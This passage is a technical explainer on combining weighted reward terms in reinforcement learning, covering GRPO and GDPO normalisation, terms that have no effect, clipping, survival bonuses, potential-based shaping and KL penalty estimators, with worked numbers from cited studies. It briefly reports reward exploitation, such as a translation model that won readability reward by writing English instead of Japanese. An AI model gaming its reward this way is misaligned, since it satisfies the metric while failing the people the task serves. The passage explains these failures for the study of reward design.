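
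*Hierarchical Bayesian Approach for Improving Weights for Solving Multi-Objective Route Optimization Problem* (Beed, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) estimates the weight of each route-planning objective from the share of people who vote for it as the most important. The paper also states that one can assume the objectives are normalised "without any loss of generality". That would be true if the weights could be adjusted to suit the scaling, but the votes stay the same whichever scaling the program uses. If 60% of people voted for travel time, the resulting weight could make a minute count for more or less against the other objectives, depending on whether the program used min-max scaling or z-scores.

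Learning the weights after scaling removes much of the problem. *MORAL* (Peschl et al., 2022) combines reward functions learned from different experts' demonstrations. For each expert, it trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and divides the learned reward by the absolute value of that policy's return. A judge then picks the better run from each of several pairs, and these choices are used to update a probability distribution over the weights.

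They divide by the return to keep the weighted totals moderate while the method learns the weights. Their model turns the difference between two runs' totals into a probability that the judge prefers one of them. If the rewards are numerically huge, the model treats even a slight preference as near-certain, and a single answer can rule out a large share of the possible weights. If the division makes one reward ten times smaller than another, later answers can raise that reward's weight to compensate, within the limits the method sets on the weights. The scaling still affects the result when there are few answers, because the method starts by treating all weights on the scaled rewards as equally likely.

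In one test, the agent had up to 75 steps to rescue six people and fight a fire. A simulated judge preferred runs that saved more people and broke ties by time spent fighting the fire. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and still spent about 40 steps on the fire. The test covers the whole method, so it doesn't isolate what the normalisation contributed.

### What constant weights can express

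Getting the scale right doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum matches what someone wants. Marler and Arora distinguish between a preference function, which exists in the decision-maker's mind and captures their preferences perfectly, and a utility function, which a designer writes down to approximate it. With positive weights, the option that maximises a weighted sum is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option improves one term without worsening another, but this is a weak guarantee because many options usually meet it. Marler and Arora point out that a designer can choose satisfactory weights in advance, dislike the solution and have to choose new ones.

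They attribute part of the difficulty to constant weights. Citing Messac, they say the weights must be functions of the objectives for a weighted sum to mimic a preference function accurately. If P is the preference function, the rate at which someone would trade a little of term i for term j is (∂P/∂xᵢ)/(∂P/∂xⱼ). This rate usually changes as the terms change, as in the earlier case of a few minutes against a whole day of another agent's time. Constant weights can match only one of these rates, and rescaling can't help because it replaces one constant rate with another.

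Recomputing the ranges during training makes the effective weights vary with what the agent has tried, which is unrelated to how much the other agent's time is worth.

Marler and Arora also warn that changing the weights in even steps may produce solutions that bunch together in some places and leave gaps elsewhere. So even when the terms are perfectly scaled, weights of one half each need not produce a result halfway between the two extremes.

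## What happens to the weights when rewards are normalised during training?

Developers now train many language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that rescales the rewards at every training step. The scale comes from a few answers the model has just written, so it changes from prompt to prompt and as the model improves. The exchange rates can therefore change during training even though the weights stay fixed, depending on which number the program divides by.

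### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

For each prompt, GRPO goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight or 16.
2. The program scores each answer on every term and adds up the weighted terms to get a total, R.
3. It subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total.
4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's totals.

This gives each answer's advantage:

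A = (R − average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose a group consists of plans A, B and C from the running example, with totals of 6.0, 6.8 and 5.8. The average is 6.2, so the totals differ from it by −0.2, +0.6 and −0.4. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.53, gives advantages of −0.38, +1.13 and −0.76. Training makes plan B more likely and the other two less likely.

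Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group average is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each answer's reward with the average of the others. Of the two normalisation steps, only dividing by the group's standard deviation can change what training aims for.

Conveniently, the division stops the overall scale of the weights from affecting the advantages. If a designer multiplies every weight by the same number, the totals and their standard deviation change by the same factor, so making the weights sum to one no longer shrinks the training steps. The division also preserves exchange rates within the group. A solved task is still worth $10 among these three answers, because the program divides every term by the same 0.53.

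Subtracting the average removes any term that is equal across the group. If all three plans took ten minutes of the other agent's time, every total would include the same −1, and so would the average, so subtraction would cancel it. The term would have no effect on that update at any weight, although it could still affect updates for other prompts.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the formula becomes 0/0 if all the totals are equal. Programs usually then set the advantages to zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each of G answers earns a single yes-or-no reward with probability p, the chance that all the totals are equal is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, this is below 1% when p is 0.5 but about 66% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied this second formula to the recorded success rates of 215,608 maths problems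 and found that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples others.

### Why a small weight can have a large effect

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers per group and two yes-or-no rewards. In one group, the answers' totals are 0 and 1, which differ from the average by −0.5 and +0.5. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.7071, gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. In another group, the totals are 0 and 2. The differences and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that, with two answers, this division keeps only the sign of the difference.

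In the running example, suppose one answer to a first task succeeds and the other fails at the same cost, so their totals differ by 10. Both answers to a second task succeed, but one costs ten cents more, so their totals differ by 0.1. GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages. When one model learns from both tasks, solving the first therefore counts as much as saving ten cents on the second, even though a solved task is worth $10 in the formula.

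*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report on a phone assistant from Alibaba, derives the general result. The reward there is s − λe, where s is 1 for success, e is a normalised execution cost and λ is its weight. If every answer in a group succeeds, s cancels and the advantage becomes

A = −λ(e − average of e) / (λ × standard deviation of e)

The weight λ also cancels, so 0.1 has the same effect as 10. The model gets a full-sized push to save effort on tasks it already solves, which can compete with the push to solve harder tasks.

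To fix this, the Alibaba team sets a minimum value for the denominator in groups with a high success rate. Suppose λ is 0.1, the costs in an all-successful group have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the minimum is 0.4. The advantages then have a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.05, compared with 1 without the minimum, and halving λ halves their standard deviation.

In a test with a 27-billion-parameter model across four training environments, the full method used 32.5% fewer output tokens than ordinary training, with about the same accuracy. When the team removed the minimum, the answers became even shorter, but training accuracy stayed substantially lower. The formula predicts this, although the result comes from smoothed training curves rather than a separate test set.

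A simpler solution is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The two pairs in the running example then get advantages of ±5 and ±0.05, in the intended ratio of 100 to 1. Leaving out the division also avoids amplifying noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that when the standard deviation for a prompt is small, dividing by it makes the updates for that prompt disproportionately noisy.

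But the division can help a model learn. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares training with and without it on two sets of maths problems, and finds the most consistent benefit in the middle of training, especially on harder prompts. A designer who removes it to protect the exchange rates may end up with a model further from the optimum.

### Normalising each reward separately

Another problem is that one reward can dominate training when nobody has chosen the rewards' scales. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage equals the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second.

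The consequences were visible when models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training a small Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model scored 0.99 for readability by writing simple English instead of Japanese.

Ichihara and colleagues instead normalised each reward within the group before adding them. Accuracy and readability then rose slightly, to 0.66 and 0.69. A judge model not used in training preferred these translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

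GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA developed, uses the same idea. It calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then applies the weights:

Aₖ = (rₖ − average of rₖ) / (standard deviation of rₖ)

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A final step rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch of prompts. It divides every term by the same number, so their ratios stay the same, but the size of the update can change. For a single reward, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that if only a quarter of the groups contain any variation, this step doubles their advantages. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

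In the two-answer example, GDPO distinguishes the groups that GRPO treats alike. An answer that beats the other on one reward gets +0.7071 before the batch step, and one that beats it on both gets +1.4142. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that GRPO loses information because many combinations of rewards lead to the same advantages. They count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most.

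More distinct advantage values don't necessarily reflect the weights more faithfully. If two rewards have equal weights, an answer that earns only the first is supposed to be as good as one that earns only the second, so giving the two answers different advantages would contradict the weights.

One of the paper's own examples also fails to show a difference between GRPO and GDPO. Three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's advantages on the two rewards are non-zero but exact opposites, so with equal weights they also sum to zero.

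### What GDPO does to exchange rates

Suppose answer 1 earns (1, 0) on two rewards and answer 2 earns (0, 0.1), with both rewards in the intended units and both weights set to one. Answer 1 has the higher raw sum, 1 against 0.1. GDPO gives answer 1 an advantage of +0.7071 on the first reward and −0.7071 on the second, and gives answer 2 the reverse. Each answer's advantages sum to zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The result would be the same if answer 2 had earned only 0.01 on the second reward.

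A third reward can reverse the ranking. If answer 1 earns (1, 0, 0) and answer 2 earns (0, 0.1, 0.1), answer 1 still has the higher raw sum, but GDPO ranks answer 2 higher because it scores higher on two of the three rewards.

GDPO turns each reward into a z-score, which in effect divides its weight wₖ by σₖ, the reward's standard deviation in the current group. The exchange rates between rewards therefore differ from prompt to prompt. In a group made up of the three plans, a solved task is again worth about $60, and plan A, which GRPO makes less likely, gets the largest positive advantage. If the designer instead builds the weights into the rewards and uses equal weights afterwards, dividing by σₖ cancels the original weights, and plan C gets the largest advantage.

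Normalising a term can exaggerate very small differences. *PersonalPlan* (2026), which trains a planner for programming lessons, sets a term's contribution to zero when its standard deviation in the group is below a threshold. It also leaves a penalty for invalid plans unnormalised to preserve its size. But GRPO normalises the resulting reward again, and subtracting the group average cancels the penalty if every plan in the group has lost the same number of points.

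### When success is rare or nearly universal

For a yes-or-no reward, the standard deviation depends only on the share p of answers in the group that earn it, and the effective weight is

w / √(p(1 − p))

After normalisation and weighting by w, the scores for a success and a failure in a group of 16 differ by 2w when eight answers succeed, about 3w when two do and about 4.1w when only one does. The gap is also about 3w with 14 successes and about 4.1w with 15. When all 16 answers succeed, the term has no effect on the group.

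GRPO also divides by the standard deviation when there is a single yes-or-no reward, which gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight. On the maths problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, the division raises these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

The average effect is milder than the formula suggests, because groups with no successes or no failures contribute nothing. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that a reward with a weight of one has an average effective weight between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1), where G is the number of answers. For 16 answers, the range is about 1.9 to 3.9. For two answers, both limits equal 1, so the weight is not distorted on average.

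Under GDPO, each reward has its own p, so the rewards' effective weights also change relative to each other. Suppose eight of 16 answers are correct and 15 are within a length limit. The only overlong answer is correct. With a weight of 1 on correctness, the table shows its advantage and that of a wrong answer within the limit, before the batch step. (These figures divide by G in the standard deviation; dividing by G − 1 changes them all by the same factor.)

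| Weight on length | Correct but too long | Wrong but within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.87 | −0.74 |
| 0.75 | −1.90 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 | −0.87 |
| 0.25 | +0.03 | −0.94 |

Under the raw weighted sum, the correct and wrong answers tie when the weight on length is 1, and the correct answer scores higher at any smaller weight. GDPO, however, discourages the correct answer more strongly than the wrong one unless that weight is below about 0.48.

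### How GDPO performed in experiments

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model must choose the right software tools and fill in their parameters. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output followed the required layout and 0 otherwise. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four answers per question, and averaged the results over five runs.

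| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though the gains on the larger model were small. The 0% from leaving out the division is more surprising, because that method keeps the stated exchange rates. It possibly happened because correctness can vary by six points and format by only one, so format differences lead to relatively small updates. With the division, a group of equally correct answers that differ in format produces a full-sized update towards the right format. Liu and colleagues used settings from an existing GRPO recipe for every method, so the method without the division might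 have learned the format with other settings. The result still shows that a model can fail to learn a term even when training keeps its exchange rate.

In maths, each answer earned a reward of 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 problems, with 16 answers per problem, and tested them on five benchmarks. GDPO led to fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one.

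On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, both methods made all three models less accurate than before training, though accuracy fell less with GDPO. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to avoid overlong answers, which was the easier reward, but gave fewer correct ones. Before training, its accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of its answers were overlong. These figures fell to 50.2% and 2.1% with GRPO, and to 53.1% and 0.2% with GDPO.

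On coding problems with three rewards, for passing tests, brevity and running without errors, GDPO had a pass rate similar to GRPO's and produced fewer programs that were too long or had errors.

Liu and colleagues then tried to restore the priority of correctness by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit on AIME. At 0.25, the rate rose to 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. Accuracy with GRPO rose steadily from 50.2% to 53.3% as the weight fell.

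They attribute the weak response to the length reward being much easier to earn. Normalisation probably contributes too. When all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, only length varies, and GRPO gives the same advantages whether the length reward's weight is 1 or 0.25. Under GDPO, normalisation raises the effective weight of the length reward for the few remaining overlong answers, as in the example with 15 of 16 answers within the limit. When every answer is within the limit, the length reward has no effect on the advantages under either method.

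### Paying the length reward only for correct answers

Their more effective remedy was to give the length reward only if the answer was also correct. If w is the weight on length, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct but overlong answer gets 1, and a correct answer within the limit gets 1 + w. Under the original reward, a wrong answer within the limit got w, so when w was 1 it got as much as a correct but overlong answer.

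GDPO also keeps this new ranking. A correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one on both rewards, so rescaling each reward separately can't reverse the order.

The table gives the share of the 7B model's AIME answers that exceeded the limit.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, paid only if correct | GDPO, paid only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
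| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With a weight of 1 on the length reward, rewarding short answers only when they were correct raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% for GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% for GDPO. Only the GDPO result was better than the untrained model's 55.4%. The change also led to many more overlong answers, partly because wrong answers no longer earned anything for being short.

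Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights now affect the model more predictably. This is clear for GRPO, where each reduction in weight has a visible effect. For GDPO, nearly all the change comes when the weight falls from 1 to 0.75, and cutting it further to 0.25 adds less than one percentage point.

A conditional reward is also no longer a weighted sum of correctness and length, because the value of brevity depends on whether the answer is correct. That suits a designer who places no value on a short wrong answer. It would suit the three-plan agent less well, since failed attempts still cost money and take up the other agent's time.

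*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition for a novelty bonus, which rewards correct solutions that differ from earlier ones. It adds the bonus after GRPO's normalisation so that the bonus doesn't shrink the correctness reward's contribution. The bonus also gives the model something to learn from when every answer is correct. On six maths benchmarks, the bonus alone raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy by 4.0 percentage points over GRPO. But the exchange rate between novelty and correctness still varies, because the program divides the correctness reward by the group's standard deviation σ and doesn't divide the bonus. A unit of novelty with a coefficient of γ is therefore worth γσ units of correctness.

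### Dividing every term by one number

The robot-learning method from *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* keeps the ratios between components, as mentioned earlier, by dividing all their advantages by one number. The program calculates the averages and the standard deviation over the whole batch:

Âₖ = (Aₖ − average of Aₖ) / (standard deviation of A₁ + … + Aₙ)

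If a batch contains only two answers, with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the first answer gets +0.786 on the first component and −0.079 on the second. The ratio of their sizes is still ten to one, and they sum to +0.7071, as with GRPO. In a larger batch, the single divisor also preserves comparisons between different situations, which GRPO loses by using a separate divisor for each prompt.

The later steps of the method deliberately depart from the weighted sum. The designer divides the reward components into tasks, such as moving forward, and regularisers, such as penalties for high motor torque. If an update for a regulariser would work against a task, the program removes the conflicting part, however large the regulariser's weight. The reported average gain of 4.6% over standard training on 13 simulated robot tasks is therefore weak evidence about the effect of normalisation.

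| Method | Divides by | Exchange rates for one prompt | Exchange rates between prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Spread of the group's totals | Kept | Lost | Magnifies small differences |
| GRPO with a minimum divisor | That spread, or the minimum if larger | Kept | Partly kept | Someone has to choose the minimum |
| GRPO without the division | Nothing | Kept | Kept | Step size depends on the reward scale |
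| GDPO | Each reward's own spread in the group | Lost | Lost | A tiny difference can offset a large one |
| One common factor | Spread of the batch's totals | Kept | Kept within a batch | Arbitrary reward scales still matter |

### Later tests of GDPO

GDPO discards the exchange rates between rewards, which is acceptable when those rates were not meaningful to begin with. Two later studies report good results in settings close to this. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on a learned preference score and a yes-or-no checklist of whether the picture matched the request. Training on either reward alone worsened the other, while GDPO improved both. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applied GDPO to image captioning, with rewards between 0 and 1 for correctness, coverage and language quality, and reports better results than with GRPO.

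Criticism of GDPO comes mainly from projects in which one term is supposed to dominate. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* rejects it because scaling each reward separately alters the effective weights and can change how answers rank. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five normalised rewards. With equal weights, slight improvements on other rewards can therefore offset a large loss of safety.

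*What Broke & Why* records four failed attempts to use GDPO or a variant of it. The plain version, with five rewards, failed, and the project attributes this to the other rewards diluting the signal for correctness. One variant crashed or became unstable. Two others learned nothing, and one of those also ran out of memory. These accounts summarise a single project's training logs, and some of the failures may come from the implementation. Even so, the project's advice matches the lesson from the length experiment, which is to reward the secondary terms only when the answer is correct.

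## In what ways can a term have no effect on behaviour?

In the running example, U = 10S − 1C − 0.1H, the term for the other agent's minutes (H) is a dead term, one that makes no difference to what the agent does in the setting considered. Without it, the three plans score 7.0, 7.2 and 5.8, so the agent still picks plan B. Deleting the cost term would make the agent switch to plan A, and deleting the success term would make it switch to plan C.

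The minutes term is outweighed, which means it would change the agent's choice if its weight were large enough. Here the weight would have to exceed 0.35, where plan C overtakes plan B. A structurally dead term has no effect at any weight, as would happen with the minutes term if every plan took four minutes.

A small change in the setting can make a term affect the choice when it didn't before. If plan A cost $1.70 instead of $2.00, it would score 7.3 without the minutes term, above plan B's 7.2. With the term, A would score 6.3, below B's 6.8.

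A term can also have no effect on an agent that compares the plans directly and still affect one that learns from advantages. If a policy in training samples each plan once, plan A's advantage is −0.3 with the minutes term and +0.5 without it. Deleting the term would make that training step push plan A's probability up instead of down, although plan B is the best plan either way.

### Terms that are always zero or constant

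The simplest reason for a term to have no effect is that its input never varies, which can happen by accident. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* is a guide to software that trains walking robots in simulation. The software goes through a list of weights, discards any that are zero, and looks up the function that calculates each remaining term. It stops with an error if a weight has no function, but if a function has no weight, the software never runs it and reports no error.

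A term can have both a weight and a function and still always be zero. The guide's reward for long steps counts only when the robot's commanded speed is above 0.2 metres per second. A team that trained the robot only at lower speeds could raise this weight from 1 to 1,000 without changing the robot's behaviour. A later section describes a documented contact cost that was always zero.

### Quantities the agent can't influence

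A term can vary a lot and still have no effect on behaviour, whatever its weight, if the agent's actions don't affect it. Suppose the designer of the three-plan agent subtracts 2 points on days when electricity is expensive. On any given day, all three plans lose the same amount, so plan B is still the best.

Such a term can still add noise to training. If a batch contains plan A from a cheap day and plan B from an expensive one, their scores are 6.0 and 4.8, and the update favours plan A. These errors average out over many batches. Comparing only plans from the same day avoids them, because the term is then equal for all the plans and cancels, as it does in GRPO when it is equal across the group.

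The LeggedGym-Ex guide warns that a plain reward for forward speed lets the robot stand still, and offers a corrected version that is supposed to require active stepping. The correction multiplies the reward by 1 if the commanded speed is above 0.1 and by 0 otherwise. But the robot doesn't choose its commands, so this condition gives it no added incentive to step. Whenever the command is above 0.1, the corrected reward is identical to the original, and a robot that stands still earns 0 under both.

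### Terms that are too small

Without the minutes term, plan B scores 0.2 higher than plan A. Adding a term that differs by less than 0.2 between the plans can't change the choice, whatever the term measures. For example, suppose the designer adds a penalty of 0.001 per line of log output, and the plans write between 20 and 150 lines. The penalties differ by at most 0.13, so the agent still picks B.

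Small differences in reward also slow learning in trained agents. Reward variance measures how much the reward differs among the answers that a language model is likely to give. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that when this variance is low, training takes a long time to raise the expected reward, even if the reward ranks every answer correctly. The minimum time scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies the minimum by ten.

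The theorem is about the whole reward, but the same reasoning applies to single terms if the program doesn't rescale them. The average update is then the sum of the updates each term would produce alone, and a term that barely varies among likely answers produces a small update. A penalty for something the model does once in 10,000 answers would have little influence at first, even if everyone agreed it was important.

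Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward can have high variance for one language model and low variance for another. A term that has little effect on one model may therefore have more effect on another.

### Saturation

A saturated term has reached a range where changes in behaviour barely alter its value. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four-legged robots on a weighted sum of nine terms. One term rewards the robot for matching its commanded velocity:

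x = exp(−e²/0.25)

Here e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. The term is 1 when there is no error, 0.37 at an error of 0.5, 0.02 at an error of 1 and about 0.0001 at an error of 1.5.

Suppose the command is 2 m/s and the robot stands still. Speeding up to 0.5 m/s takes it a quarter of the way to the target but raises the term by only about 0.0001. If the faster movement adds more than that to the weighted penalties for effort or jerkiness, standing still scores higher. The problem is much smaller at 0.75 m/s, the forward speed that Rudin and colleagues commanded in their simulated tests, where the term is 0.11 if the robot stands still and 0.37 if it moves at 0.25 m/s.

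The LeggedGym-Ex guide recommends this exponential shape because it always lies between 0 and 1, while a plain error can grow without limit. But the designer has to choose the scale carefully. The guide's example foot-placement reward uses exp(−error/0.01), where the error is the sum of the squared distances between the feet on the ground and their targets. If all four feet are 10 centimetres off, the term is about 0.02, and at 20 centimetres it is about one ten-millionth.

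Strictly, these terms are outweighed, because a large enough weight would make even a ten-millionth count. A hard limit can make a term structurally dead, meaning that no weight can make it count. In the molecule-design system described earlier, every value beyond an objective's upper bound scores exactly 1, so the objective cannot affect the ranking of molecules that are all past the bound.

### Clipping the total

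Some programs add up the weighted terms and then replace a negative total with zero. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 in one time step for matching its commanded speed, loses 0.5 for tilting and loses 0.1 for jerky motion. Its reward is max(0, 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.1) = 0. Without the penalty for jerky motion, the reward is max(0, 0.2 − 0.5), which is also 0. That penalty has no effect in this step, whatever its weight, because the total is already below zero without it. If the robot earned 0.8 for speed and the penalties stayed the same, the penalty for jerky motion would lower the reward from 0.3 to 0.2.

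LeggedGym-Ex clips totals in this way by default, according to its *legged robot config*. The program adds each weighted term to its logs before it clips the total, so the logs record a penalty of 0.1 for jerky motion in the first step, even though the robot's reward was zero with or without the penalty.

Two penalties can also mask each other's effects. If the reward is max(0, 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.3), removing either penalty alone leaves it at zero, but removing both raises it to 0.2. A designer who tested each removal separately could wrongly conclude that neither penalty has any effect.

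Clipping can help when an episode ends as soon as the robot falls. If every step scored −0.4, falling after ten steps would give a total of −4 and staying up for 1,000 steps would give −400, so the robot would score higher by falling quickly. With clipping, both episodes score 0. However, the robot gains nothing by reducing its penalties until the total rises above zero.

By its own description, LeggedGym-Ex is based entirely on legged_gym, the code that Rudin and colleagues released. Their paper gives the reward as a weighted sum and doesn't mention clipping. A LeggedGym-Ex user who relied on the paper's formula would therefore expect every penalty to count towards the reward at every step.

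### Fixed bonuses per step

A bonus of b at every step adds bT to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. If all episodes last 1,000 steps, every policy gets the same 1,000b, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. The bonus matters when the agent can end an episode early or prolong it.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and a bonus of b for every step. Reaching the goal takes 100 steps and ends the episode, which otherwise runs for 1,000 steps. Reaching the goal scores 1 + 100b and avoiding it scores 1,000b, so reaching it scores more only if b is below 1/900, or about 0.0011. With a bonus of 0.01, reaching the goal scores 2 and avoiding it scores 10, so the best policy is to avoid the goal.

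Designers of walking robots use the same effect deliberately. The example reward in *Rewards*, from the documentation for the robot-learning library mjlab, includes a term called "alive" with a weight of 1 and a small penalty for motor torque. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that stays upright receives the "alive" reward for longer.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested three values of such a bonus on simulated walking robots. With no bonus, the robots had great difficulty finding even a basic walking gait. When the bonus was too large, they learned to balance without stepping forward. The default value of 1 did significantly better than the others.

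In *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021), an episode ends if the robot's centre of mass strays too far from a reference path. Until then, the robot earns a positive reward at every step, and the size of that reward depends only on how efficiently it moves. The robot learns to stay near the path because leaving it would end the rewards. If episodes had a fixed length and the robot kept earning this reward wherever it went, it would have no incentive to stay near the path.

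### Potential-based shaping

*Learning to Locomote* calls the survival bonus a form of reward shaping, a broad name for extra rewards that help an agent learn. Many such rewards, including this bonus, also change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is a special form that leaves the best policy unchanged by design.

The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each situation s, such as minus the distance to a goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, the program adds

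F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same at any weight.

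Suppose the agent starts three steps from the goal, the potential is minus the distance, and γ is 1. Each step towards the goal earns 1 and each step away loses 1. Walking straight to the goal earns 3, and so does taking one step back and then four forward. If the designer rewarded forward steps without penalising backward ones, the detour would earn 4, and the agent could earn more by pacing back and forth.

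Shaping can still speed up learning, because the agent gets feedback after its first step instead of only when it reaches the goal by chance. It doesn't change the exact advantage of an action, because the expected return after the action and the expected return from the situation both fall by Φ(s). But training programs have to estimate these returns, and a well-chosen potential can make their estimates useful sooner, though a badly chosen one can delay this.

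In GRPO, shaping may not even affect learning. If γ is 1 and the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards add the same amount to every answer's total, so they cancel within the group.

The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. If a time limit stops the agent two steps from the goal and the program uses a potential of −2 there, the shaping rewards total −2 + 3 = 1. Stopping one step closer would earn 2, so the shaping term rewards the agent for ending near the goal. One remedy is to add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, as Rudin and colleagues do when an episode times out. An accurate estimate cancels the potential at the final state.

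### The KL penalty

The KL penalty mentioned earlier is β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the version from before training. The divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no. If the model answers yes with probability 0.8 and the reference model with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.193, using natural logarithms.

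Real models have far too many possible answers to add up, so programs estimate the divergence from a sample. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. If r is π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

In the example, K1 is 0.470 for yes and −0.916 for no, while K3 is 0.095 for yes and 0.584 for no. Both average to 0.193. K3 is often preferred because it varies less.

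The program can subtract the estimate from the answer's reward, treating it as a fixed number like any other term, or add it to the loss, which is the quantity that training lowers. If the estimate is added to the loss, the program calculates its gradient (how the estimate changes as the model's parameters change) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the estimate. An estimator that gives the right value on average can still give the wrong gradient.

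### Why K1 in the loss has no average effect

The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the parameters of the model in training, so they drop out of K1's gradient:

∇K1 = ∇log π(y) − ∇log π_ref(y) = ∇log π(y)

Under on-policy sampling, the answers come from the current model, so each one appears with probability π(y). The average gradient is therefore

Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = Σ π(y)·∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

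The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one.

If the only parameter in the example is the probability of yes, p = 0.8, the gradient of K1 is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for yes and −1/0.2 = −5 for no. The average gradient is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. The table gives the average gradient for every estimator and placement, calculated the same way. Its last column shows how training went in the on-policy maths experiments by Shah and colleagues.

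| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 1.386 | – |
| K1 in the reward | 1.386 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several weights |
| K3 in the loss | 1.875 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.489 | Partial or complete collapse |

A positive gradient means reducing the penalty moves p down from 0.8 towards the reference model's 0.5. K1 in the reward pulls p towards the reference with exactly the right strength. K3 in the loss also pulls p towards the reference, but with a different strength, because its gradient is that of a divergence with the two models' roles swapped. K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here, so the penalty pushes the model away from the reference.

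### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems, sampling five answers per problem. They tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and compared training with K1 in the loss to training without a penalty.

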